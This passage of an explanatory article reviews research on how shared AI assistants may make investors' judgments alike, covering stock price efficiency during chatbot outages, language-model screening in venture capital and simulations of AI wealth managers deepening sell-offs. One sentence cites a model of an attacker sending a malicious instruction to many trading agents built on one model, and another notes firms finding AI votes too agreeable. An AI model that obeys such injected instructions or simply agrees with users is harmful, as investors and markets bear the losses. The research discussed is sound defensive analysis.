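Cheng, who co-wrote the 2025 outage study, told Lee that the efficiency gains came from a fairly small number of people using ChatGPT to trade. He said there would "only be one voice in the market" if everyone relied on one tool.

Wang (2026) models this idea in *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption*. As more investors adopt language models, their trades contain more information, but their errors also become more correlated. Prices in the model therefore become more efficient at first, then less efficient as adoption grows.

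A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the price equals investors' average view of the retailer. Those without an assistant share an error of typically 10%, perhaps because they all read the same analysts. Those with an assistant share a separate error of typically 8%. If a fraction *a* of the market uses the assistant, the variance of the price's error is

a² × 8² + (1 − a)² × 10².

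In this example, the price is typically off by 10% if no investors use the assistant and by 8% if they all do. The typical error is smallest, at 6.2%, when about 61% use it, because the mistakes of users and non-users partly cancel. The market loses that benefit if everyone uses the assistant.

Wang also tested the idea with data from ChatGPT outages. Variance ratios rose during the outages, which Wang interprets as slower price discovery. A variance ratio compares how much prices vary over a longer period with what their variation over shorter periods would imply. It is above 1 when price moves tend to continue, as they do when prices absorb news slowly, and below 1 when they tend to reverse. A rise therefore indicates lower efficiency only if the ratio was already near or above 1. If shared overreactions had been keeping it below 1, a rise towards 1 during an outage would support He's account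 instead.

Wang then used the outages to estimate how exposed each company was to ChatGPT. Efficiency improved more for companies with greater exposure after the launch, but the gains peaked about 10.5 months later, in mid-October 2023. Retail investors' profits also improved relative to institutional benchmarks.

The timing fits the model but does not show that correlated errors caused the decline. If users moved to rival chatbots over time, a company's exposure to ChatGPT would become a poorer guide to how many of its investors used AI, and the measured gains would shrink. Market conditions also changed during 2023. A better test would compare companies with different levels of AI use at the same date, since the model's peak depends on how many investors use AI.

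*The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) suggests another reason researchers might disagree about whether AI makes prices more informative. Suppose one investor learns from a retailer's supplier that the retailer has doubled its orders, while another uses AI to find a pattern in the retailer's published accounts. Both may trade profitably, but only the first adds information to the price that wasn't already public. In Shimao's model, an AI that gets more out of public data relies less on private clues, so its user trades less on them. In one numerical example, as advanced AI spreads, the information prices reveal beyond the best analysis of public data falls by about 13%, while the information they provide to an observer with simpler tools rises by about 36%.

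A study could therefore find better or worse prices depending on whose knowledge it takes as the starting point. Shimao also gave two recent models, GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, the same financial data and a hypothetical private estimate of a company's earnings. When past market returns were included, GPT-6.1 Sol changed its forecast about 6% less in response to the private estimate than GPT-5.2 did. The test covered only 50 cases, but it suggests that better models may give less weight to the private knowledge that keeps investors' views different.

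### Records that could settle the dispute

Studying outages at several AI companies would help show how much switching between assistants matters. *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* (LeCompte, 2026) describes such a study, designed by Lu, Xu and Vulicevic (2026). It covers failures of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between March 2023 and November 2025 that coincided with company news and continued past the market's close. It separates severe failures at one provider from failures at several. If people simply switch providers, only the joint failures should change how prices respond to news. This comparison would show whether AI in general affects prices, but not whether its users make the same mistakes.

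Answering that question requires records of each account's trades, linked to what the account holder asked the assistant and what it replied. A brokerage app with its own chatbot could hold both the trading records and the conversations. Researchers could then compare pairs of users who received similar answers about the retailer with pairs of non-users who had seen the same news. If the users' trades matched more often, and the difference disappeared during outages, the assistant would be making their judgments more alike. Comparing later returns on the users' and non-users' trades would show whether the users shared an insight or an error. The records would also show who switched to another chatbot during an outage and who postponed a trade until service returned.

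Ecker and colleagues (2026) analysed people's questions to a chatbot about shares. They also had the chatbot's answers, but not the users' trades. According to HEC Paris, they found that more questions about a stock went with wider spreads, heavier trading and stronger signs of informed trading. They do not claim that the chatbot moved prices. One of the researchers told CUHK Business School that such tools mostly reflect existing market sentiment. In that case, AI answers and trades would move together even if nobody acted on the answers.

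New data would also better reflect how investors use AI now. Fifteen of He's 21 outages happened in 2023, and five came before the release of GPT-4 in March of that year, when ChatGPT could not search the web. An investor who wanted it to analyze that morning's news had to paste in the text. Assistants now find the news themselves, so investors who use the same model are more likely to rely on the same sources too. Today's assistants also make fewer basic errors and have more close competitors. Researchers could repeat the share-trading studies with current assistants by using Wu's registry, which lists the dates of thousands of outages at 30 providers in 2025 and 2026.

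## Venture capital and due diligence

Researchers can study how ChatGPT outages affect stock trading because exchanges record every trade, but there is no comparable record of investment in start-ups. Start-ups that hope to grow fast raise most of their money from venture capital funds, which pool money from pension funds, endowments and other investors to buy stakes in young private companies. A fund makes a handful of investments a year and seldom reveals which companies it turned down. Its choices matter beyond private markets because companies that once had venture backing make up 41% of the value of the US stock market, according to Jackson and Strebulaev.

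### From a thousand leads to a vote

The average American venture firm considers 200 companies and invests in four, according to a survey cited in *Machine Learning About Venture Capital Choices* (Lyonnet and Stern, 2025). For *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Venture Capital* (2026), Hellmann, Gansäuer and colleagues interviewed 30 people at venture firms between May and December 2025 to find out where AI enters this process. They chose firms that make substantial use of AI, so the interviews describe early adopters rather than the typical fund.

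Funds used to find companies mainly through introductions, but many now also subscribe to databases such as Harmonic, PitchBook and Crunchbase, which alert them when a start-up hires quickly or its website traffic jumps. Software then screens the companies by extracting the same facts from every pitch deck (the founders' slides) and founder profile, scoring each company and keeping those that score above a threshold. One firm reduces about a thousand leads a week to a few dozen. Another estimated that only the top 5 to 7% of teams get a partner's direct attention.

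The fund then investigates the remaining companies, a stage called due diligence. Its staff read contracts and financial models, talk to experts and question the founders. Language models search and summarise the documents, turn sales records into measures such as customer retention, and draft parts of the memo for the partners. Finally, an investment committee decides. In nearly all the firms only people vote, and some that had tried non-binding votes by AI found the systems too agreeable or too fragile to give an independent opinion. The two exceptions are a fund that requires a positive signal from its model before the committee considers a deal, and another that invests entirely by algorithm.

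AI has the most influence early on, when funds reject most companies and people give each one the least attention. Tang and Carson (2026), in *DealsFlow*, describe a screening system at Sapphire Capital Partners, a British fund manager where two of the paper's four authors work. A language model reads the pitch deck, the company register and the results of up to ten web searches, then scores six categories, including the market, the founders and sales so far. Ordinary code combines the scores and can only lower them. For example, if no outside source supports a high score for the market, the code caps it at 78 out of 100 for an early-stage company and 60 for a more mature one. A second call to the same model looks for contradictions and can take up to 20 points off each category.

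In a trial with 20 applications, analysts' time per application fell from 44.7 to 18.9 minutes, although 70% of the reports needed at least one correction. For 142 of the manager's past investments, all at least three years old, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.45 with each investment's realized or unrealized return multiple, compared with 0.38 for an unconstrained language model. Both correlations may be too high, because the searches returned current web pages and successful companies have more of them. Outside sources supported 64% of the factual categories for investments that later more than doubled in value, compared with 38% for those the manager wrote off.

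The system can reject an application by itself but cannot approve one. A person will therefore check a weak company that it scores too high, but a good company that it scores too low may be rejected without anyone reviewing it. Tang and Carson could not measure how often this happens because they tested the scores only on companies that the manager had already backed.

### Ten funds and one unusual company

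Overlooking a good company can cost a venture fund more than backing a bad one, because a bad investment can lose only what the fund put in, while a few investments earn most of the fund's money. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, cite estimates that about half of venture-backed start-ups return nothing and that 10% of investments produce 85% of returns. In 1999 Sequoia Capital invested $12.5 million in Google, and its stake was worth $4 billion when it sold in 2005. Missing that investment would have cost Sequoia more than a long run of failed investments of the same size.

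Bessemer Ventures declined to invest in Google, Apple, Intel, FedEx, eBay and PayPal. These companies grew anyway, because a founder needs only some investors to say yes. This protects companies from one investor's mistake only if other investors don't make the same one.

Suppose a good but unusual company approaches ten funds, and each has an 80% chance of overlooking it. The chance that all ten overlook it depends on how many of them use the same screening tool, assuming that tool also has an 80% chance of overlooking it.

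| How the ten funds screen | Chance that all ten miss the company |
|---|---|
| Ten independent judgments | 11% (0.8¹⁰) |
| Five share one screen, five judge independently | 26% |
| Two independent screens, each with five funds | 64% |
| One screen for all ten | 80% |

Each fund is as good at its job in the last row as in the first. In every row, an average of two of the ten funds want to invest in each unusual company. With separate judgments, the offers are spread across most of these companies, but with one screen a fifth of them get ten offers each and the rest get none. The companies with ten offers can then start a bidding war, so the funds may overpay for the companies they do find.

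Keeping people in charge of the final decision helps less than one might expect. Suppose the shared screen drops the company half the time. When the company passes, each fund's partners judge it independently and overlook it 60% of the time. Each fund still misses it in 80% of cases overall (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6), but all ten miss it in just over 50%. Nearly all of these shared misses come from the screen, because partners don't get to discuss a company it has dropped.

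The 11% figure understates how often all ten funds would have missed an unusual company before AI, because funds already shared some blind spots. Suppose every fund has a 95% chance of missing each company in the same half of these companies, perhaps because the founders come from an unfamiliar industry, and a 65% chance of missing each company in the other half. Each fund still misses 80% on average, and the error correlation between two funds is only 0.14, but all ten now miss the company in 31% of cases. A shared screen would then be an improvement if it spotted more than 69% of unusual companies. The threshold would be 89% if the funds were fully independent.

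Investors cannot sell start-ups short, but this matters little when they all underrate a company, because short selling only corrects excessive optimism. The remedy is a contrarian who invests at a low price. But start-ups raise money in stages, which exposes early investors to what strategy+business' *The Impact of Financing Risk on Innovative Startups* calls financing risk. If the funds that would provide the next round all use the same screen, the contrarian may be right about the company and still lose the investment when it runs out of cash. Some founders can manage without venture capital by relying on early sales or loans from relatives, but a company that needs years of research before its first sale usually cannot, so it may never get started if every fund rejects it.

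### One partner's conviction

Many funds deliberately protect minority opinions. For *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation*, Malenko, Nanda and colleagues (2020) surveyed 55 of the largest American venture firms, and 35 replied. For seed investments, the earliest kind, 60% of these firms let one enthusiastic partner, the champion, go ahead whatever the others think. Another 30% allow it unless someone vetoes it. At the next stage only 20% use a champion rule, and even fewer do for mature companies. The same firms change their rule as companies grow, so differences between firms cannot explain the pattern. In *Catching outliers*, a later version of the paper, the firms say they use champion rules to catch outliers.

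Their model explains why this might work. Each partner sees a different side of a company, such as its team, product or market, and the company's value is the sum of these sides. If extreme values are rare, as in a normal distribution, an outstanding company is usually very good on most sides, so most partners will like it. But early start-ups seem to follow distributions with much heavier tails, in which an outstanding total usually comes from one extraordinary side and several mediocre ones, so most partners see a mediocre side and vote no.

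In a numerical example by Malenko and colleagues with five partners and 25 investments, the chance of backing at least one company that returns ten times the money or more is 55.7% with a champion rule, 20.2% with a majority rule and 15% if all partners must agree. These figures come from a model with chosen inputs, and the researchers did not compare the actual returns of funds with different rules. In the model, the champion rule fails if partners push pet projects for their own benefit.

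Letting a fund invest when a single partner champions a deal works only if partners know different things. Suppose each of five partners has a 20% chance of recognising an outlier. If they judge independently, at least one will recognise it 67% of the time, but a majority will do so only 6% of the time. If all five instead rely on the same AI-written memo, which is right about the outlier 20% of the time, the fund invests in 20% of cases under either rule. A fund that relies on champions then loses most of their benefit without changing its voting procedure, while a fund that requires a majority catches more outliers than before. Relying on champions also lets through more bad investments. If each partner independently has a 5% chance of falling for a bad company, at least one will do so 23% of the time.

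Some evidence suggests that disagreement is itself a good sign. Hellmann and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gius of venture competitions at MIT, which found that start-ups that divided the judges more did better afterwards. Amplify Partners' *Building an Outlier Firm* goes further and claims that committee voting screens out outliers, though the fund is advertising its own approach.

### Busy markets before AI

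Venture funds often moved together long before they used AI. Gompers and Lerner (2000) found that when more money flows into venture funds, the funds pay higher prices for new investments, but the companies are not correspondingly more successful. They attributed the higher prices to competition for a limited number of attractive companies. This "money chasing deals" can happen even if funds form their opinions independently, because each has more to spend.

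Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf tested whether venture funds back worse companies when they rush to invest. They studied 12,285 American start-ups that received their first venture funding between 1985 and 2004, following them until the end of 2010. They compared companies first funded in busy quarters, when many others also got their first funding, with companies first funded in quiet ones. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of activity raised the share that went bankrupt from 20% to 35%. But among the companies that went public, it also raised the value at flotation by $54 million, more than a sixth of the average. The companies from busy quarters that went public also had more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often.

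More failures together with bigger successes suggest that funds took more risk, since carelessness alone should not have made the successes bigger. Inexperienced funds rushing in do not fully explain the result, because the same investors changed what they backed between quiet and busy periods. The larger successes, however, went mainly to experienced investors.

Plentiful money itself seems to make venture funds more adventurous, probably because they are less afraid that nobody will pay for the next round. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf tested whether busy periods are instead just the times when risky new technologies appear. They predicted venture activity from the money that buyout funds, which purchase established companies, had raised five to eight quarters earlier. Pension funds and endowments tend to increase their commitments to buyout and venture funds together, but buyout fundraising should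 have little to do with which inventions are about to arrive. The increases in venture activity predicted this way were even more strongly linked to both failures and large successes.

Herding does not always narrow choice. In these years, funds invested at the same time but backed more unusual companies. AI screening could do the opposite by steering funds towards similar companies without affecting when they invest.

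### What algorithms choose, and what funds chose without them

Human investors also had narrow tastes. Lyonnet and Stern studied 121,936 French companies founded in 1998, 2002, 2006 or 2010. They used official surveys and tax records, so they could see how companies performed with or without venture backing. They trained an algorithm on companies from the first three years, using only facts that an investor could have known at the start, and tested it on those founded in 2010.

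The algorithm and the funds largely agreed. The median venture-backed company ranked at the 83rd percentile for predicted chance of a successful exit, meaning a sale or flotation. But funds also backed some companies that were predictably poor and passed over others that were predictably good. They gave too much weight to traits common among successful founders. Given how much each trait adds to the predicted chance of an exit, men were 1.4 times as likely to get funding as they should have been, founders in Paris twice as likely, and graduates of elite schools three times as likely. Lyonnet and Stern's explanation is that investors exaggerate a stereotype that has some truth in it.

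A founder from Lyon without an elite degree could approach ten funds and meet much the same doubt at each, even if the funds shared no software.

The researchers estimate that funds would have raised their average return multiple by 40% if they had dropped the half of their investments with the worst predictions, and by nearly 200% if they had backed only the 1% of companies with the best predictions. These figures are uncertain because the data do not show which companies wanted venture capital, and the researchers had to impute returns. When they considered only the industries and places where funds already invested, the gain from choosing the best predictions fell to 50%. Nanda calls for even tighter comparison groups in *Discussion of “Machine Learning about Venture Capital Choices”* (2025). The gains would also shrink if every fund used the algorithm, because they would all bid for the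 same 1% of companies.

An algorithm trained on how companies performed might give the founder from Lyon a better chance, but one trained on which companies got funding would repeat the funds' habits. Several of the people Hellmann and colleagues interviewed worried about this, and some firms give elite education less weight in their scores or hide founders' gender from the model.

Bonelli's *Data-driven Investors* provides the main evidence on real funds that adopted such tools. It reports that venture firms adopting data technologies such as machine learning shifted towards start-ups whose businesses resembled earlier ones. Within that group, the firms became better at avoiding failures but less likely to pick the rare major successes. Bonelli defines those successes, in HEC Paris' *How AI Skews VC Funding Away from Breakthroughs*, as start-ups that go public or obtain highly cited patents.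 He attributes the pattern to past data containing plenty of information about companies similar to past ones and little about breakthroughs.

Data-driven funds therefore changed in the opposite direction from funds in busy markets, which had more failures and larger successes. If many funds adopt the same kind of tool, the unusual companies in the ten-fund example will probably lose out. However, Bonelli compared each fund's choices with earlier start-ups, not with other funds' choices. Two data-driven funds could both favour familiar business models and never want the same company. He also studied data technologies in general, and a language model may judge an unfamiliar business differently because it can read the founders' description of the business.

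Data tools can also widen a fund's view. ECGI's *Breaking Network Barriers in the Era of Data-Driven Venture Capitalists* describes how they let investors follow thousands of start-ups through hiring, web traffic and founders' backgrounds instead of waiting for introductions. A shared tool may let all ten funds find a founder who knows nobody in venture capital and whom they would otherwise have missed. The founders most at risk from such a tool are those who leave few public traces or whose traces it misreads.

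### Can language models pick founders?

*VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models on 9,000 anonymous profiles of American founders. The profiles listed education, previous jobs and earlier companies, and each model had to predict whether the founder's latest company would succeed. A company succeeded if it was sold or went public at a valuation of more than $500 million, or if it raised more than $500 million. 9% of the founders met this definition. The table shows seven of the models.

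| Model | Share of its picks that succeeded | Share of all successes it found |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.1% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5 | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| o3 | 42.4% | 7.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37.6% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 29.1% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.2% | 59.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 69.1% |

The models differed in how strict they were. By these figures, GPT-5 picked fewer than 1% of founders, while Gemini 2.5 Flash picked about half. A fund that used GPT-5's answers as a filter would reject more than 95% of future winners. It could avoid this by asking GPT-5 to rank companies and deciding for itself how many to meet.

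Chen and colleagues conclude that several models beat leading venture firms. In reality, only about 1.9% of start-ups succeed to this degree, compared with 5.6% of the leading firms' investments. If GPT-4o kept the same error rates at the real success rate, about 7% of its picks would succeed. That looks slightly better than the leading firms, but the comparison is loose. Funds can choose only among founders who will take their money. The benchmark also counts a company as unsuccessful only if it had no exit and no substantial later funding, so it seems to leave out companies with middling results. Leaving them out makes the task easier than the one funds face.

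A model's memory of founders can also skew such tests. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o less thoroughly anonymised profiles, the share of its picks that succeeded rose from 29.1% to 45.8%, probably in large part because it recognised some of the founders. A fund that tries out an assistant on famous past deals may therefore be testing the assistant's memory rather than its judgment.

The study does not report whether the models found the same winners, which is what matters for the ten funds. Together, the four strictest models would have found about 23% of all successes if their winners were almost entirely different, but only 8% if they were the same.

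Other tests of the models' skill have given mixed results. *PHBench* (2026) asked three Gemini models to predict which start-ups would raise a Series A, usually the first large funding round, from anonymous figures about their launches on the website Product Hunt. Of each model's top 50 companies, between two and six did, compared with eight for a statistical model trained for the task. The language models were given only numbers, though much of their advantage lies in reading text.

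*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested how well language models working from text could predict fundraising on Kickstarter, a website where the public pays for products in advance. The test used 30 technology projects that were still raising money, so no model could have known the results. Each model compared every pair of projects and predicted which would raise more. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the final ranking by money raised. Three investors with business-school training reached between 0.04 and 0.45, and the combined ranking of 346 managers reached 0.19.

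Several models also ranked the biggest successes near the top, which counts against the view that AI can only recognise average companies. But one project raised about 36% of all the money, so this result depends heavily on that project. Kickstarter backers also decide within weeks and buy a product, while a venture fund waits years for a company to grow.

This contest comes closest to measuring how alike models' judgments of new ventures are. Most versions of GPT-5 produced rankings that correlated at 0.80 to 0.97 with one another. Some of that agreement reflects accuracy. Each of these versions had a correlation of about 0.7 with the actual outcome, so two of them would agree at about 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 even if their errors were unrelated. Removing that part gives an error correlation of roughly

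(0.80 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 0.6

for the least similar pair and 0.94 for the most similar. Two funds that pay for different versions of GPT-5 might therefore get nearly the same ranking, including most of its mistakes. Part of the shared error is luck that no judge could have foreseen, however. GPT-5 had also written the project summaries that every judge read, so anything it left out was missing for all of them.

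Pooling models barely helped. Combining Gemini 2.5 Pro with GPT-5 Mini raised the correlation with the outcome from 0.74 to 0.77, which was not statistically significant, and pooling all 20 models did worse than Gemini alone. The human investors agreed much less with one another, but mostly because some of their rankings were close to random. Choosing at random does give an unusual company a chance, but it is just as likely to pick a bad one.

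### Do funds that share a tool choose the same companies?

No study has yet measured whether funds that use the same assistant reject or back the same companies more often than other funds do. The nearest evidence comes from interviews by Hellmann and colleagues. Several interviewees said that once enough funds subscribe to the same databases, they receive the same alerts and pursue overlapping lists of companies. Founders the databases flag may get several offers in quick succession. This fits the bunching in the ten-fund example, but the interviews don't quantify the overlap and could not reveal which companies every database missed.

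Hellmann and colleagues expect AI to broaden founders' access to funding and shift bargaining power towards them. That seems likely for founders who score well on the common signals. Other founders gain few independent chances of funding when more investors subscribe to the same database.

Founders may also make themselves look more alike. Some already tailor their websites and profiles to keywords they believe AI systems rate highly. If this works, funds will see more companies that appear to match their screening criteria, and investors will learn less about a business from a high score.

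Funds differ in how they use the tools. Some score founders mainly on work experience, while one ignores founders' traits altogether, so two funds can disagree about a founder before either has met her. Specialist funds build their own classifiers for industries that general databases cover badly. Funds also gather private information through due diligence, but they gather less of it when they all ask similar models to summarise the same company documents.

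Investors also still imitate one another directly. Smaller funds often wait for a famous firm to lead a round and then try to join it, and the fully algorithmic fund in the interviews judges start-ups by the record of their earlier investors instead of assessing the founders. Founders reinforce the pattern by preferring famous investors. Jackson and Strebulaev found that investors who only just made the Forbes Midas List, a ranking of venture capitalists, gained better access to highly valued start-ups. Two funds' portfolios could therefore overlap because the funds use the same assistant, use the same database or want to follow the same famous investor.

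To separate these causes, researchers would need to know which companies applied to several funds, what each fund's tools reported about them, and at what stage each fund rejected them. They would also have to follow the companies that nobody funded, as Lyonnet and Stern could with French tax records. Some of the necessary records already exist inside individual funds, because systems such as DealsFlow store the sources and scores behind each screening decision.

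## When similar judgments become simultaneous selling

Regulators associate shared AI models with crashes because investors in listed shares can sell by the next morning, unlike venture funds that have all overrated a start-up. Similar opinions alone do not cause a crash. If a thousand users of one assistant all own the retailer's shares because they think the shares are cheap, they have no reason to sell together until something else happens.

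### From a shared opinion to a forced sale

The opinion first has to produce a crowded position. Suppose the assistant's users hold $300 million of the retailer's shares, and $20 million of the shares trade on a normal day. If the users wanted to sell a third of their holding at once, the sale would equal five days of normal trading. Many of the people who would usually buy after a price fall, because they think the company is worth more, already own the shares.

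Then a shock lowers the share price. The shock may be unrelated to the retailer, such as one large holder selling because it needs cash. How the other holders respond depends less on their opinion of the retailer than on how they paid for the shares. Someone who used her savings can wait, but a fund that borrowed may have to sell.

Take a fund with $25 million of its own money and $75 million of loans, all invested in shares. Its lender allows it to hold at most four times its own capital. If the shares fall by 5%, they are worth $95 million and the fund's capital is down to $20 million. It may now hold only $80 million of shares, so it has to sell $15 million worth, even if it thinks they have become a bargain. In general,

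forced sale = (m − 1) × holding × percentage fall,

where m is the permitted ratio of shares to capital. Here that is 3 × $100 million × 5%. For an investor who borrows nothing, m is 1 and the forced sale is zero.

These sales push the price down further and force more sales. If each 1% fall leads to sales that lower the price by another κ%, the total fall is

initial fall × (1 + κ + κ² + …) = initial fall / (1 − κ).

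A 5% fall grows to 6.25% when κ = 0.2, to 10% when κ = 0.5, and to 25% when κ = 0.8. Heavier borrowing, a larger crowd and a thinner market all raise κ.

Investors can build up positions in calm markets that they later have to sell. *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets* (Qiu and Han, 2026) models a trader whose preferred holding, ignoring trading costs, is the expected return divided by γσ², where γ is the trader's risk aversion and σ is recent volatility. If volatility halves, the preferred holding quadruples. When volatility returns to its old level, the trader has to sell three quarters of the shares. Traders with different forecasts would sell at the same time if they measured volatility the same way. Qiu and Han also suggest that AI traders that process market data similarly may disagree in normal times and converge under stress. They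 present these effects as hypotheses, without evidence from real markets.

### August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, some of the world's most successful hedge funds suffered record losses. These quantitative funds used statistical models to buy hundreds of shares and sell short a roughly equal value of others, which was supposed to protect them from swings in the overall market. The S&P 500 index rose on 7 and 8 August, when their losses were already severe.

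Khandani and Lo (2007) tried to reconstruct the episode in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* The funds kept their trades secret, so the researchers simulated a simple strategy of the same type. Each day it bought American shares that had lagged the market the day before and sold short those that had beaten it.

| Day in August 2007 | Return with $1 bought and $1 sold short per $1 of capital | Return with $4 bought and $4 sold short per $1 of capital |
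|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |

The right-hand column is probably closer to what funds experienced. As more money went into such strategies, the simulated return fell from an average of 0.57% a day in 1998 to 0.15% in 2006. To match the 1998 returns, a fund would have needed positions about four times as large with the same capital. Competition between funds with similar ideas gave them a reason to borrow more, which made them more fragile as a group.

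Khandani and Lo suggest that a large fund or a bank's trading desk quickly liquidated a portfolio of this kind, possibly to cover losses on mortgage debt. Selling the shares it owned and buying back those it had sold short moved prices against every fund with similar positions. Those funds then reduced their own positions to limit their losses or satisfy their lenders, which caused further losses on Thursday.

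Friday's rebound is the best evidence that the selling did not reflect bad news about the companies, but funds that had already cut their positions gained less from it. Based on the returns in the right-hand column, a fund with $100 million before Tuesday's trading had about $75 million on Thursday evening. On Friday it recovered to about $93 million if it had kept the same ratio of positions to capital, but only to about $84 million if it had halved that ratio.

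The funds could end up with similar holdings without copying one another because they looked for patterns in the same historical data, and many used the same few commercial risk models. AI assistants might correlate investors' judgments in much the same way, by giving them a common source. The funds' shared judgment does not seem to have been wrong, since the simulated strategy soon became profitable again. Investors can get caught in a rush to sell even when the insight they share is real.

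Khandani and Lo (2008) examined stock transactions in a follow-up paper, also called *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* They concluded that funds had begun selling such portfolios in July, and that traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell began withdrawing money on 8 August. Forced sellers therefore found fewer buyers when they needed more. Both papers rely on simulated portfolios, and Khandani and Lo call their explanation tentative. No one has publicly identified the fund that sold first.

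The chatbot portfolios that Carlin and colleagues collected had two fifths of their money in semiconductor companies. They resemble the crowded holdings of 2007 but lack the borrowing that forced investors to sell those holdings.

### A simulated market of AI wealth managers

Automatic selling rules can force investors to sell, as a lender can. Kohli estimated that the clients of AI wealth managers count as only about 2.0 independent investors, and also simulated how such clients would affect a falling market.

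Each of several thousand clients has an AI agent that forms a view, chooses a portfolio, checks its risk and trades. The agents can hold cash and shares in 20 large American companies. Prices follow stretches of real daily returns from 1990 to 2022, plus the effect of the agents' own trades. In the main version, the clients own 5% of the market.

The model has three channels through which the agents' trades can become correlated:

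- **Data and risk models.** All agents estimate risk from the same prices with the same formula.
- **Opinions.** Many agents use the same provider's model, and different providers' models partly agree.
- **Automation.** Risk rules respond to the same price moves, and clients consult their agents more often after a large one. The daily chance of a consultation is 10% plus 15 percentage points for each standard deviation that the index moved the day before.

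Half of the agents follow a volatility target. Suppose a client normally keeps 60% of her money in shares and has a target of 12%. If the measured volatility of her portfolio rises to 24%, the rule halves her shareholding to 30%. Three in ten agents follow a drawdown rule, which halves the client's shareholding once her portfolio has lost 15% from its peak. Neither rule depends on whether shares have become cheap. Kohli compares the result to portfolio insurance, in which investors used formulas to sell shares as prices fell in the crash of October 1987.

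The main measure, tail liquidation, is how far the agents' own trading lowers the market index over five days in the worst 1% of cases. It was 0.6% when clients owned 1% of the market, 1.4% when they owned 5% and 2.2% when they owned 15%. These declines were about 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as with a traditional automated adviser that held the same views but reviewed clients once a month on staggered dates. That ratio is uncertain because it comes from only three runs at each ownership level.

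Kohli then replayed past crises with clients owning 10% of the market. In the 2020 replay, the agents deepened a fall of about 40% by almost 9 percentage points. They did not deepen the slower declines of 2008 and 2022, because they sold early and bought back before the lowest point.

Concentration among AI providers did not increase tail liquidation. When agents acted on strong views, tail liquidation was about 1.4% with a single provider and 2.1% with fully independent views. Stronger views increased crowding in individual shares, and the largest five-day price moves that agents caused in those shares grew from 3.9% to 4.9%, but tail liquidation hardly changed.

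### Which results follow from the assumptions

Concentration has so little effect mainly because agents in the model act on their opinions by moving money between shares. An agent that turns against the retailer sells the retailer's shares and buys another company's. If every agent does this, the retailer's price falls and the other company's rises, but the index barely moves. Kohli built the agents to stay close to a fixed proportion of wealth in equities, so ordinary changes of opinion seldom make them all leave the market. A real assistant, however, might tell all its users on the same morning that a recession is coming.

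Kohli's experiment with false information comes closer to that case. For five days, some or all agents received an overly pessimistic view of returns. The index fell by up to 1.05% when the false view reached only a provider serving 80% of clients, and by up to 0.19% when it reached only one of ten equal providers. When it reached every provider, the index fell by 1.22% in the concentrated market and 1.28% with ten equal providers, so concentration made almost no difference. Ross and colleagues likewise found that models from different companies made mistakes when they all read the same false commentary.

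Provider concentration can therefore increase market-wide selling if one provider's model is wrong about the whole market. This fits a mathematical argument in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) about an attacker who sends a malicious instruction to many trading agents that run on one model. Adding more agents on that model gives no protection and makes the attack more rewarding for the attacker. Using different models and limiting what agents can trade both help.

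The assumed link between trading and prices also matters. In Kohli's model, the effect on a share's price grows with the square root of the imbalance between buying and selling. Suppose agents sell one extra unit of every share. A share with no previous imbalance falls by 1. If agents had already sold four units, its total fall grows from 2 to 2.24, and if they had bought four, its rise shrinks from 2 to 1.73. A general sale therefore lowers prices less when agents have already moved between shares, which is why concentrated opinions could even reduce tail liquidation. When Kohli made the price effect proportional to the imbalance, most of the apparent benefit of concentration disappeared, although the margins of error are too wide to show that the two results differ.

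Automatic rules can drive the selling only because Kohli gave them to so many agents. The rules come from existing investment strategies, but Kohli had to assume what proportions of clients follow them because no one has data on how widely AI wealth managers would use them. The model also has no investors who deliberately buy when the agents sell, or who sell first because they expect the agents to follow. In August 2007, other traders first worsened the fall by withdrawing and may then have helped end it by buying.

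### What reduced the selling

Kohli tested six remedies at different strengths and in combination. The table gives the change in tail liquidation and in clients' risk-adjusted yearly return.

| Remedy | Tail liquidation | Clients' return, percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal AI providers | no clear change | +0.03 |
| More personal views | +6% | +0.41 |
| Random noise added to views, strongest version | +12% | −2.26 |
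| Trades spread over five days | −24% | +0.40 |
| Different risk-rule settings for different clients | −52% | −0.02 |
| Limit on the agents' share of daily trading | −35% | 0.00 |
| The last three together | −63% | +0.36 |

The trading limit took effect when the agents' orders reached 20% of normal daily volume, and then capped them at 10%. When it was used alone, it took effect on about 15% of days. When the agents also traded more slowly and used varied rules, it took effect on fewer than 1% of days.

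The best remedy depends on the rule. When all agents used volatility targets, varying the settings cut tail liquidation by 65%, while slower trading cut it by only 19%. Varied settings stop the agents from reacting in the same way to market volatility, which slower trading does not change. With drawdown rules, slower trading cut tail liquidation by 34%, and varied settings had no clear effect. Under those rules, an agent sells half a client's shares at once. Spreading out the sale lowers prices less, so fewer other clients reach their limits.

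Kohli repeated the combined test under 14 other sets of assumptions, and tail liquidation fell by 59 to 70% each time. Clients' returns did not reliably improve, so the safest conclusion is that the remedies did not measurably reduce them. The 14 versions do not test the most important assumptions, because they all kept the automatic rules and the opinions that mostly move money between shares.

To reduce crowding in individual shares, Kohli recommends both more providers and more personal views. Among agents with strong views, more personal views reduced moves in individual shares relative to the index by 15%, and more providers reduced them by 5%.

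A supervisor would also need a way to see the danger coming. Kohli proposes an index proportional to

σ√s / (1 − κ),

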